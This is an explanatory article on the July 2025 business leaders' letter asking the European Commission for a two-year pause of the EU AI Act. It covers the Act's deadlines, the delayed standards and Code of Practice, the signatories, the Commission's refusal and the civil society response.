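# The July 2025 "Stop the Clock" letter asking for a two-year pause of the EU AI Act

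## The AI Act's deadlines and the calls for delay before the letter

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but under the original text most of its obligations were set to begin later, in stages running to August 2027. On 3 July 2025, a month before the second stage, several dozen chief executives of European companies published an open letter asking the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a two-year delay. People in Brussels call this kind of delay "stopping the clock". In the month before the letter, governments, a trade association and a group of startups had already asked for delays, on different grounds and for different lengths of time.

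### The timetable in June 2025

A company's duties under the Act depend mostly on what people use its AI for. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are either used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring, or built into products already regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many different tasks and which power chatbots. Its duties apply to the provider, the company that puts the model on the market.

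Article 113 set the dates. The table is based on its original wording, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, and on the fuller list in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What starts on that day |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited uses; duties on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI providers; deadline for member states to name their authorities and pass laws on penalties |
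| 2 August 2026 | Duties for Annex III high-risk systems; transparency rules; start of enforcement |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI in Annex I products |

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the two high-risk dates in July 2026. In June 2025, companies were still planning for the dates above.

The AI Act's obligations for GPAI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine providers for breaching them. Article 113 brought the GPAI chapter into application on that date "with the exception of Article 101", which lets the Commission fine GPAI providers. The Commission confirmed that it could impose penalties only from 2 August 2026, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. Under *Article 111*, providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 had until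 2 August 2027 to comply.

Warnings in June 2025 that the GPAI rules would apply within weeks were accurate only for companies preparing to release new models. Even those companies could not be fined by the Commission for another year.

### The missing standards and the late Code

The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write harmonised standards at the Commission's request to turn those requirements into technical specifications. A company that builds its system to a harmonised standard gains what the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* calls a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume from the start that the system meets the matching requirement. A company can still comply without a standard, but it then has to work out what the general wording demands and defend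 its interpretation.

The presumption begins only after the Commission has checked the finished standard against the Act and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. So a standard has to be finished some time before the deadline to be of any use.

CEN and CENELEC had been due to deliver the standards in August 2025, a year before the Annex III duties, but by early June the date had slipped well into 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act's entry into application* (2025). The Substack newsletter adamleonsmith attributed the delay partly to the drafting committee, which is one of the largest and most diverse in European standardisation and works by consensus. It also noted that the Commission had asked for standards in areas with no existing state of the art. In October 2025 the two bodies announced exceptional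 measures, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a target of making the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026, which would miss the original high-risk deadline of 2 August 2026, as some had warned in June 2025.

GPAI providers were waiting for the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that a provider can sign to show how it complies with the GPAI chapter. Article 56(9) of the Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, three months before the GPAI duties began. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission hints at delaying the AI Act* (2025) reported that the drafters missed that date after a range of stakeholders objected to their drafts. By mid-June officials expected the final version in early July. The Commission and the member states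 would then have to assess whether it was adequate before it counted as a compliance tool. The Code came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began.

The Commission was also late with its own guidelines on the prohibited uses, which it issued on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect.

Companies therefore had two separate complaints, one about the missing standards for high-risk systems, which face deadlines in 2026 and 2027, and one about the Code for GPAI models, which face a deadline in August 2025. The missing standards were a decent reason to postpone the high-risk duties but no reason to postpone the GPAI duties. Several of the calls for delay did not distinguish between the two complaints.

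### How a stop-the-clock amendment works

The application dates are part of the Act's text, so the Commission cannot suspend them by itself. It has to propose an amendment, which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU (the member states' ministers) must both adopt. A stop-the-clock amendment changes the dates and leaves the substance for later, so there is less to negotiate. Kai Zenner, head of office for Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, told Andrews in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that substantial revisions would probably take longer to negotiate than changing a word or two around the dates.

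People calling for a delay to the AI Act had in mind the EU's postponement, a few weeks earlier, of two laws on corporate sustainability. One law covered reporting and the other due diligence (the duty to check a company's operations and suppliers for harm). The Commission proposed the postponement on 26 February 2025 as part of a wider simplification package, described by the law firm Garrigues. The Council agreed its position on 26 March. On 1 April the Parliament voted to use its urgent procedure, which let it skip the committee stage, and it adopted the text on 3 April (Ashurst, *EU Parliament adopts Stop-the-clock Omnibus Proposal and process to simplify ESRS starts*, 2025). The Council gave its final approval on 14 April, and the directive entered into force on 17 April. It gave large companies that had not yet started reporting two more years and delayed the due diligence rules by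 one year.

The "Stop the clock" directive went from proposal to adoption in 47 days. It moved that quickly because Parliament and the Council agreed to leave the Commission's proposal unchanged, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts 'Stop the clock' directive* (2025). A single amendment backed by a determined majority would have led to negotiations.

At the same pace, a proposal to delay the AI Act made on 6 June 2025 could have become law around 23 July, just before the GPAI duties began to apply. A proposal made on 3 July, the day of the executives' letter, would have passed around 19 August, too late for the GPAI deadline but well before the high-risk ones. The Commission had no proposal ready and was planning a package of changes to its digital laws for the last quarter of the year.

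### Governments in June

There were reports in May that the Commission might postpone parts of the Act. The idea appeared in an official document on 2 June, when Poland, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated a ten-page paper on simplifying digital law. The press treated the paper as a proposal to delay the Act. The US Chamber of Commerce went further, announcing that Poland would "formally propose" a stop-the-clock mechanism. Helzer and Torres (2025), writing for the Chamber, strongly supported the mechanism.

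The Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025) mentions delay in only one row of a long table. The idea there is to apply the delay mechanism used for sustainability rules to technology laws "if compliance tools like standards are not available", with the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act as examples. Polish officials presented the table as a summary of stakeholders' ideas, "offered for further analysis". The stakeholders they had consulted included many industry associations, thirteen of which attended a round table in April. The paper was on the agenda under "any other business" when telecoms ministers met in Luxembourg on 6 June, and the Council of the EU's *Draft minutes* (2025) record only that the Council took note of it.

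Ministers used the occasion to take positions. Jan Kavalírek, the Czech deputy minister of industry, asked for two more years. Andrews reports that he wanted to postpone everything not yet in application, while heise online's *AI Regulation* reports that he wanted to postpone only some of it. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was "very open" (Table.Media, *AI Act*, 2025) to reviewing an extension of the deadlines, citing the missing standards. Spain was wary. Its minister, Óscar López, backed simpler rules but not deregulation: "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks." Denmark, which was about to take over the presidency, made a different and larger request for a general moratorium on new digital rules.

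Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told the ministers that if standards and guidelines were not ready in time, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the ...". She also complained that the discussion itself had created uncertainty and made companies less willing to engage with the rules. At the press conference afterwards she promised no "back-slide" from the Act's main objectives, according to Pinsent Masons' *Ideas to simplify EU digital rulebook put to law makers*. Zenner told Andrews that the Commission was "heavily divided". In early July Virkkunen had still not ruled out a postponement, and she put off a decision until late August.

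Five days after the meeting, Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, said his government wanted enforcement to wait only where the compliance tools were missing. He rejected an unconditional pause in the interview, published as *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready* (Bertuzzi, 2025). He saw problems with both ways of setting a new start date. Some people feared that a date tied to the standards would never come, since companies help write the standards and could stall. Others expected to be in the same position after a fixed six-month delay. For the GPAI rules, he conceded that no amendment would arrive by August and suggested an informal deal in which the Commission would not take countries to court for failing to implement them. Bertuzzi understood that talk of delay within the Commission had so far covered only the high-risk duties.

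Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson was the first head of government to join the calls for delay. On 23 June he briefed the Swedish parliament's committee on EU affairs before a summit in Brussels. According to the transcript (Riksdag, 2025), he cited the Act as an example of confusing EU rules because it was to take effect without common standards. He warned that Europe could fall further behind and that companies might hold products back from the European market, and he promised to raise this at the summit. He did not use the word "pause" in that passage, but two days later his office confirmed to Privacy Daily that he would bring up pausing the Act's implementation (*Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure*, 2025).

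By then, a delay also had opponents. Zenner and Hallensleben argued in *Don't abandon our values* that a pause under pressure from industry and Washington would be a loss of nerve. But they conceded that a few more months to prepare for the high-risk duties "might even be imperative", in a passage quoted in Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?* The two camps were closer on the high-risk dates than their language suggests.

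### The trade association and the startups

CCIA Europe is the Brussels arm of a trade association for large, mainly American technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. On 5 June it had complained about the August deadline. On 26 June, as the summit opened, it asked EU leaders to postpone implementation "until all missing elements are in place". CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) did not specify how long the delay should last. It singled out the GPAI rules due on 2 August, but justified the delay by the lack of "necessary standards", which are tools for high-risk systems. Standerski had been warned that an open-ended postponement of this kind might never end.

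The startups followed on 30 June with a letter, which Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) published. Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health-technology company Kry, had started drafting it the week before, inspired by Kristersson, and gathered close to 30 signatures within days. The signatories included Anton Osika, cofounder of the software company Lovable, Steffen Tjerrild of the AI video company Synthesia, and the investor and podcaster Harry Stebbings. They wrote that "a well-calibrated pause does not equate to delay for delay's sake" and called the planned rollout a "rushed ticking time bomb".

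Their argument differed from the large companies' and partly conflicted with it. Julia Elf, Schildt's cofounder in a newer venture, told Sifted that the bigger players "will probably be fine", because they can afford lawyers and compliance staff, while startups might move away or lose investors. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia worried that without a harmonised baseline, each member state would interpret the rules in its own way.

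The chief executives' letter followed three days later, and some coverage confused it with the other appeals. Quinn's *Tech Leaders Call to 'Stop the Clock' on EU AI Act* attributed a single request for a two-year delay to startups, investors and corporate leaders. Tech Defused's *EU CEOs want to stall the AI Act* listed Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, among the companies behind the executives' letter, but CCIA Europe had represented them in its own appeal. Schildt's letter was also separate, and its best-known signatories were founders and venture capitalists. The 3 July letter came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of companies, and asked for a two-year delay, whereas CCIA Europe had not specified a length.

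## What the letter asked for and who signed it

The executives addressed their letter to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen; executive vice-presidents Virkkunen and Stéphane Séjourné, who handles industrial policy; and Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner in charge of simplifying EU law. They did not write to the Parliament or the member states, which would have to vote on any delay but could not propose one. The text, headed "Stop the Clock", is well under 700 words long and is on the website of the EU AI Champions Initiative.

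### The argument

The signatories began by saying they expected AI to remake energy, manufacturing, life sciences and defence, much as steam power once remade industry. They therefore saw as much at stake for Europe's established companies as for its technology sector. They linked this to the competitiveness problems that Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had described in a 2024 report for the Commission.

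The signatories wrote that Europe had until then balanced regulation and innovation well, but that "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" were upsetting the balance. They said these rules made it harder for Europe to produce leading AI companies and for everyone else to use AI on the scale that global competition demands. This complaint was about EU regulation in general, but much of the press, including China Daily, reported it as criticism of the AI Act.

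The signatories discussed the Act itself only in terms of its timing. They said companies were uncertain about what they would have to do because the guidelines and standards were unfinished and the Code of Practice had not been published. They therefore asked the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" before the "key obligations" began. They argued that this would give companies time for "reasonable implementation", give lawmakers time for "further simplification of the new rules", and show investors that Europe was serious about simplifying its laws.

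The letter makes a weak case against the Act. The signatories named no article they wanted changed and gave no figure for the cost of compliance. They wrote that they had "developed detailed proposals" and were ready to work on them with the Commission, but did not publish them with the letter. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether "simplification" meant less paperwork or weaker protection for the people affected by AI systems.

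RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* interpreted the signatories as accepting the Act's principles and objecting only to its mechanics. This is a fair reading of the letter's tone, since they listed "regulatory guardrails" among Europe's advantages and said they were committed to trustworthy AI. The reading fits less well with their request for simplification, which could cover almost anything.

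Hugo Weber, of the French ecommerce software company Mirakl, was more specific. He told Sifted that Mirakl was "comfortable with 90% of the AI Act" (*Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act*, 2025). Under the Act, a company that uses an AI system, called a deployer, becomes a provider with heavier duties if it makes a "substantial modification" to the system. Weber complained that nobody could define that term. He also worried that regulators in the 27 member states would each interpret the Act differently, which is expensive for a company without a large legal department. These are real problems, but a delay solves neither. Solving them would take a clearer definition, perhaps only a guideline, and coordination among regulators.

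### The dates implied by two years

The signatories asked for a two-year pause but did not specify new dates. The dates below add two years to the original timetable.

| Duties | Original date | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of new GPAI models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Annex III high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2029, if the request covered them |

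The last row is uncertain because the letter's wording is ambiguous. The letter asked for the delay to cover the GPAI duties and "obligations on e.g. high-risk AI systems" that were to start in August 2026. That is the date for Annex III systems, and the letter did not mention the later date for Annex I products. The "e.g." also leaves open whether the request included the transparency rules and the start of enforcement, which were both due in August 2026 too.

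A similar gap exists for GPAI models. Providers of models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply. If lawmakers had moved only the starting date by two years, old and new models would have come under the rules on the same day, but if they had also moved the grace period, older models would have stayed outside the rules until August 2029.

The request to delay the rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) also came very late. The signatories wanted the delay in place within 30 days, but even the postponement of the EU's sustainability rules had taken 47 days.

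### Time to comply and time to rewrite

The two purposes of the delay, compliance and simplification, need different justifications. A company that accepts the high-risk requirements as they stand but has no standard to build to has a good claim to more time, and the date of the standards determines how much. The original plan left a year between the standards and the Annex III duties. The standards bodies later moved their target to the fourth quarter of 2026, so restoring that year would have meant moving the duties to about December 2027, a delay of sixteen months.

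Two years is eight months longer than that. The signatories could not have known the later target in July 2025, and the standards had already slipped once, so some padding was reasonable. For GPAI models, the same calculation gives a delay of only about ten weeks, because the Code came out about that late.

The missing documents justify some extra time, but they aren't evidence that the Act needs rewriting, since a law can be sound even if its standards are late. To argue for rewriting it, the signatories relied on their general complaint about complexity. The Commission was already planning a package of changes to its digital laws and a wider review, which the executives mentioned, and a two-year pause would have left time for both. That length suits rewriting the Act better than waiting for the missing documents.

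The purposes also conflict. If lawmakers reopen the Act's requirements, the drafters of the standards may have to redo part of their work, and companies have little reason to spend money preparing for rules that may change. SiliconANGLE's *Europe's biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU's landmark AI Act* (2025) quotes Patrick Van Eecke, of the law firm Cooley, as saying that the Act fails to give industry "the most important thing", which is certainty. A delay with a fixed end date would provide some certainty, but rewriting the Act during the delay would remove some of it, at least until the new text was settled.

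Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, expected a delay to lead to a rewrite of the Act, whether or not anyone intended one. He told SiliconANGLE that AI was changing so fast that the Act would have little relevance by 2027 or 2028, and that lawmakers would probably need entirely new rules. By the same reasoning, rules written in 2027 would have aged by 2029 too.

### The signatories

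The number of signatories varies by account. The Financial Times counted the chief executives of 44 companies, according to SiliconANGLE. AFP's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) reported 46 "top executives", and Quinn counted 49 business leaders. RCR Wireless listed 50 organisations. By July 2026, the Initiative's site listed 58 names.

Late additions account for the last jump. All 50 organisations on the RCR Wireless list are also on the site, along with eight others:

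- the companies Autone, Circus, CM.com, Freepik, Photoroom and TNG Technology Consulting
- the Dutch Startup Association
- ASD, which represents the European aerospace and defence industries

The smaller differences probably arose partly because some reports used earlier versions of the list and partly because they differed on whom to count. Three of the 50 organisations were associations and one was the Initiative itself. Without those four, the total is 46, the same as AFP's. But heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* also gave 46 while counting "forums and associations", so the match may be a coincidence.

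Of the 58 people on the site, 52 signed for companies, five for associations and one for the Initiative. The best-known companies are the industrial firms Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, Philips, TotalEnergies, Siemens Energy and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. Less expected companies include the sugar producer Südzucker and the jigsaw puzzle maker Ravensburger. BNP Paribas and the insurer Axa represent finance, where the Annex III rules on credit scoring and some insurance pricing apply. The supermarket chain Carrefour is also on the list.

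Most of the rest are younger technology companies. A few develop their own AI models, including Mistral, Black Forest Labs (image generators) and ElevenLabs (synthetic voices). The others mostly build products with AI or sell software to businesses. The letter's backers overlapped slightly with those of the startups' letter of 30 June. Quinn lists the Dutch mapping company TomTom among the firms behind the earlier letter, and TomTom's cofounder Harold Goddijn signed this one.

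Only a handful of these companies could expect to come under the GPAI duties directly, but the others had indirect reasons to care. Weber told Sifted that if American developers carried out threats to withdraw from an over-regulated Europe, companies like Mirakl would lose access to the best models and fall behind competitors elsewhere. SiliconANGLE reported that many business leaders feared that merely using a large language model would expose them to the rules for the biggest technology firms and to copyright infringement claims. This fear is partly a misunderstanding of the GPAI chapter, which does not impose a provider's duties on a company just for using someone else's model.

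"Business leaders" is a safer description of the signatories than "chief executives", the term press accounts usually used. The published list has no job titles. Many signatories were chief executives, including Guillaume Faury of Airbus and Ola Källenius of Mercedes-Benz, but some held other posts. Grazia Vittadini, who signed for Lufthansa, was its chief technology officer. Bernard Charlès was executive chairman of the French software company Dassault Systèmes and had already stepped down as chief executive. Maurice Lévy no longer ran the advertising group Publicis.

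### Siemens Energy and Siemens AG

Siemens Energy signed the letter through its chief executive, Christian Bruch. The company makes turbines and grid equipment and has been listed separately since Siemens AG, the industrial technology group, spun it off in 2020. Some reports, including one in China Daily, named "Siemens" as a signatory, but Siemens AG appears neither on the list that RCR Wireless printed nor on the longer one on the Initiative's site.

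The name is only one reason the mistake is easy to make. Siemens also backed the Initiative when it launched, according to HLTH's *General Catalyst Launches EU AI Champions Initiative* (2025), so a reader who knew this could reasonably have assumed that the company had signed the Initiative's letter.

Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens AG, said he had declined to sign a letter of this kind because the request did not go far enough. He was speaking to the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung in a joint interview with Christian Klein, the chief executive of the software company SAP. According to osna.fm's *EU AI Rules Need a Reboot, Say Tech Giants*, Busch saw no point in pausing the law only to bring in a stricter version later, and wanted lawmakers to use the time to change its substance. He criticised the Act for contradicting and overlapping with other rules, and called the Data Act,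 a separate EU law on access to data, "toxic" for digital business models. In May 2026 he was among the executives who signed an article calling for simpler digital rules, as heise's *Wake-up call from industry* reported.

Revill (2025), in *Siemens and SAP call for EU to revise its AI regulations*, reported for Reuters on 13 July that the letter Busch turned down came from companies "including Google owner Alphabet and Facebook owner Meta". Other outlets repeated this. Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* described the request from 46 chief executives and then, as if it were a different document, a letter from Google and Meta that Busch had refused to sign.

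Alphabet and Meta did not sign the 3 July letter, but CCIA Europe's appeal covered them. The head of Siemens was probably asked to sign the Initiative's letter rather than that appeal, since a trade association would have had no obvious reason to ask a company head to sign its statement. The Initiative was collecting signatures from the heads of large European companies, and Siemens had supported it. osna.fm's description of a letter from various industry representatives seeking a temporary halt also fits the Initiative's letter better.

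Busch most likely meant the 3 July letter, and Reuters most likely confused it with the American companies' appeal, but the accounts of the interview do not settle the question. His complaint that a pause alone was too little does not quite match the letter, because the signatories asked for simplification as well as a pause. Their vagueness about the changes they wanted might explain the mismatch.

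### The EU AI Champions Initiative

General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, launched the coalition behind the letter on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit, an international meeting hosted in Paris by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. More than 60 companies took part at the start, including Airbus, Volkswagen and Mistral. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, who heads General Catalyst's European business, coordinated the coalition's work and later signed the letter on its behalf. General Catalyst's *An Ambitious Agenda for European AI* (2025), which served as the coalition's programme, called for modernising Europe's infrastructure and building a more competitive technology industry.

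Most of the attention at the launch went to the €150 billion promised for European AI over five years. International investors had "earmarked" the money for AI-related opportunities, according to Fortune (2025). That is a looser commitment than a budget. Von der Leyen said in Paris that EU funds would "top up" the pledges, so the Initiative had the Commission's goodwill from its first day.

The coalition also wanted simpler regulation from the start. Euronews (2025) reported at the launch that the group would work with the Commission to "create a drastically simplified AI regulatory framework". TechCrunch similarly described the project as based on the view that regulation had dragged down Europe's approach to AI and made it too complicated. The launch was in February, when the Code was not yet late and the standards were not due for another six months. The coalition wanted simpler rules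 before any of these documents were overdue, which is a reason to take the letter's request for a rewrite as seriously as its request for time.

The Initiative had grown to about 110 companies by the time of the letter, according to SiliconANGLE. Its site says it has more than 110 supporting organisations, with 3.7 million jobs between them. Not all of these supporters signed the letter, since even the longest list of signatories has only 58 names, and the signatories claimed to employ only "hundreds of thousands" of people.

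General Catalyst had a financial interest in at least one signatory, Mistral, having led the funding round of about €600 million that Mistral announced in June 2024. Mistral was one of the few signatories that the GPAI duties would bind directly, so postponing them would have spared it some cost and legal risk. General Catalyst's investment may help explain why a coalition made up largely of companies that use AI also asked for a delay to the rules for companies that build the models, though not why Airbus and BNP Paribas signed, as they had their own reasons to want more time.

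## The Commission's refusal and the critics' objections

The Commission's first reaction, on the day of the letter, was fairly mild. A spokesperson said the Commission's commitment to the Act's goals "remains unchanged" and that the Code of Practice might take effect only at the end of 2025, Chee (2025) reported for Reuters. The Commission refused the pause on 4 July, at its midday press briefing, after a Bloomberg journalist asked when companies could expect a yes or a no.

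### The briefing of 4 July

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said "There is no stop the clock" and also ruled out a grace period and a pause. According to the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), he explained that the deadlines are part of a law that the Parliament and the Council had adopted and the Commission has to enforce. "There's very little we can do about it," he said. The Act already contained one grace period, though, a year in which GPAI providers could not be fined.

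Regnier did offer companies talks with the Commission on when the Code should start, a service desk to help them comply with the Act, and a package to simplify digital law later in the year. The Bloomberg journalist asked what it meant to delay the implementation of a voluntary code. Regnier replied that companies would sign it and could discuss when their commitments would begin. This offer was worth very little, because a provider that accepted it would still have owed the same legal duties from 2 August.

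The simplification package mattered more because the Commission could use it to propose new dates. Another spokesperson told Euractiv that "all options remain open" on the package. IAPP (2025), the publication of a privacy professionals' association, repeated the remark alongside Regnier's refusal.

A second journalist then brought up an interview Virkkunen had given to Politico earlier that week. According to the journalist, Virkkunen had said that the standards would be ready in August, that the Commission would decide that month whether to stop the clock, and that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final. The journalist told Regnier that the first statement was wrong, because nobody expected the standards before the summer of 2026, and asked whether the other two still held.

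Regnier said he would "of course" confirm what Virkkunen had said, then turned to the standards, which "will be ready when they will be ready". When asked again whether a decision was coming in August, he returned to the standards. He never withdrew her statement or explained how it fitted with his own.

Out-Law News' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025) summarised the interview as promising a decision on the high-risk rules only. Even on that reading, Virkkunen's statement contradicts Regnier's, because he was not speaking only about the GPAI rules. He had included the high-risk date of August 2026 in his list of fixed legal deadlines.

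The journalist was right about the standards. According to *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a presentation by CEN and CENELEC to national officials, the Commission had sent the two standards bodies a new request that spring with a deadline of August 2026. Under Virkkunen's rule that companies need a year after the standards are ready, the high-risk duties could not sensibly begin before August 2027, a delay of about a year, whatever the Commission decided in August. She still held to the rule in November, when she told Euronews that standards "need to be ready one year before the next phase".

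### What the Commission could have done

Regnier's reason did not answer the request. The executives had asked the Commission to propose an amendment, as it had for the sustainability laws, not to ignore the deadlines. The Commission can't waive the dates because they are set in law, but that is no reason not to ask lawmakers to move them.

He had a better argument against delaying the GPAI duties, which was that there was no time left. They were to apply 29 days after the briefing, too soon for an amendment even at the pace of the sustainability postponement. Lawmakers could still have suspended the duties a few weeks after they began, and with fines a year away, the gap would have affected providers little. But that would have been odd, because providers would have had to start complying in August and could then have stopped in the autumn. By then they would have had the Code, whose absence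 was the main argument for waiting.

The high-risk duties were still thirteen months away, which left plenty of time for an amendment. The Commission could reasonably have said it was undecided, but it said no in public and kept considering the question. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act* that, as of 6 August, observers expected no decision before September. Bertuzzi described companies as stuck in "regulatory limbo" and saw an opening for opponents of the rules to lobby for changes. A company that took Regnier at his word would have spent those months preparing for a date that the Commission in November proposed to move.

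### The Code and Mistral

The Code appeared six days after the briefing. Thirteen independent experts had drafted it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The GPAI duties began to apply on 2 August, as planned.

Most of the large developers accepted the Code, some grudgingly. By 6 August Anthropic and OpenAI had signed and Google had promised to, although its executive Kent Walker warned of slower AI development in Europe. Meta had not signed, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of "over-reach". Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out that a provider that does not sign the Code must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way.

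Mistral, which had signed the executives' letter on 3 July, was the first leading AI company to agree to sign the Code. OpenAI became the second on 11 July, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025), so Mistral committed no more than eight days after the letter.

Asking for a later deadline is consistent with preparing to meet the current one. The Commission had already refused the delay by the time Mistral signed the Code, and the GPAI duties would apply to Mistral whether or not it signed. Signing gave it a recognised way to show compliance, and declining to sign would have gained it no extra time.

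However, Mistral's speed weakens the case for postponing the GPAI duties. The executives had complained that these duties were about to start and the Code had still not been published. Mistral was willing to commit by the day after publication, so it evidently did not need two years to study the document. But agreeing to a code is easier than carrying it out, and the executives also wanted time for the GPAI rules themselves to be simplified.

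### "Big Tech's lobby playbook"

On the day of the letter, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, attacked the calls for delay. Its researcher Bram Vranken described "Delay. Pause. Deregulate" as "Big Tech's lobby playbook" for weakening rules that protect people from biased and unfair AI systems. In a statement that IAPP quoted, he also accused the Commission of a "misguided obsession with competitiveness and deregulation".

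Vranken's phrase fits the wider campaign better than it fits this letter. Chee quoted him in a report that named Google and Meta among the companies seeking a delay, but those two appealed through CCIA Europe, not through the executives' letter. Most of the letter's signatories were European, and many buy AI from the companies usually called "Big Tech". General Catalyst, which convened the signatories, is American, but it is an investor and much smaller than Google or Meta.

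In 2026 the heads of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, all of which had backed the letter, joined those of Ericsson, Nokia, SAP and Siemens in a standing lobby group with direct access to von der Leyen. They want faster deregulation and easier mergers so that Europe can build its own champions before the United States and China pull further ahead, according to The Next Web's *Europe's biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group*. Vranken's suspicion of their motives may be fair, since these are large companies lobbying for lighter rules, but they are also trying to catch up with the American firms he named.

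His point is strongest on who would have benefited. The executives asked for two more years for all GPAI providers, and the largest are American. Google, Meta and OpenAI would have received the same delay as Mistral without signing anything. The signatories could reply that they depend on those companies' models and would suffer if the models left Europe, as Weber of Mirakl had argued. That interest is real and their own, but it led them to ask for the same thing as Big Tech on the GPAI rules.

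### The joint letter of 9 July

Five days after Regnier's refusal, 43 civil society organisations and nine individuals, most of them academics, wrote to Virkkunen, Séjourné and Dombrovskis to oppose any delay or reopening of the Act. The organisations included Amnesty International, the consumer federation BEUC, the digital rights network EDRi and Corporate Europe Observatory. Their text, the 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), refers to the ministers' discussions in June, the coming simplification package and calls from "parts of industry" to stop the clock, but does not mention the executives' letter.

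The organisations found the industry's complaint about missing standards "especially regrettable" because they considered companies "mainly responsible for delaying this process". If so, companies were asking to benefit from a delay they had mainly caused. The organisations gave no direct evidence for this claim, but their footnote on the standards cites Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a study of the committee that CEN and CENELEC set up to write the standards.

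### Who delayed the standards

Neither body publishes the names of the committee's members, so the researchers searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people who claimed to take part. They found 143, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 worked for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. More than half of the company representatives were European and nearly a quarter worked for American corporations, including four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM. The Commission told the researchers that the committee had more than 200 experts, so the sample left out at least a quarter of them.

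The Commission has given two different accounts of the balance between industry and other participants on the committee. In January 2025 it acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants". In a later reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it cited a survey of the committee in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Some of those independents may be consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted as industry. The Commission admitted that it had no official statistics.

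*Bias baked in* is mostly about companies' influence on what the standards require, which is a separate problem from delay, and a majority on a committee doesn't prove that its members slowed the work down. But the paper does describe one long delay in detail. Big technology companies, largely American ones, wanted to reuse an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the quality management systems that the Act requires. Other experts objected that the standard deals with how an organisation runs itself, whereas the Act regulates products. The Commission agreed that the standard was unsuitable, partly because it defines "risk" as risk to the organisation, while the Act means risk to people's health, safety and rights. The dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

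Corporate Europe Observatory also reported that some interviewees suspected companies of delaying on purpose because they preferred to settle standards at the international level, where they are stronger. It offered no document or named witness to confirm this. The quality management standard is only one of five foundational standards, and the others were late too.

The standards bodies have never blamed companies for the delay. In April 2025 they said the work would run into 2026 so that the standards would "reflect the state of the art and ensure consensus" (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). They gave similar reasons in their September presentation to the Council of the EU, and added that the topic had attracted many experts who had never drafted a standard. These reasons are plausible, but the bodies would be unlikely to accuse their own participants of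 obstruction in front of national governments.

The Commission is partly responsible for the late standards. It sent its first request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published, so the drafters started writing standards for a law whose text could still change. That request set a deadline of April 2025. The Commission told the Ombudsman that its officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The new deadline of August 2026 left no time between the standards and the start of the high-risk duties.

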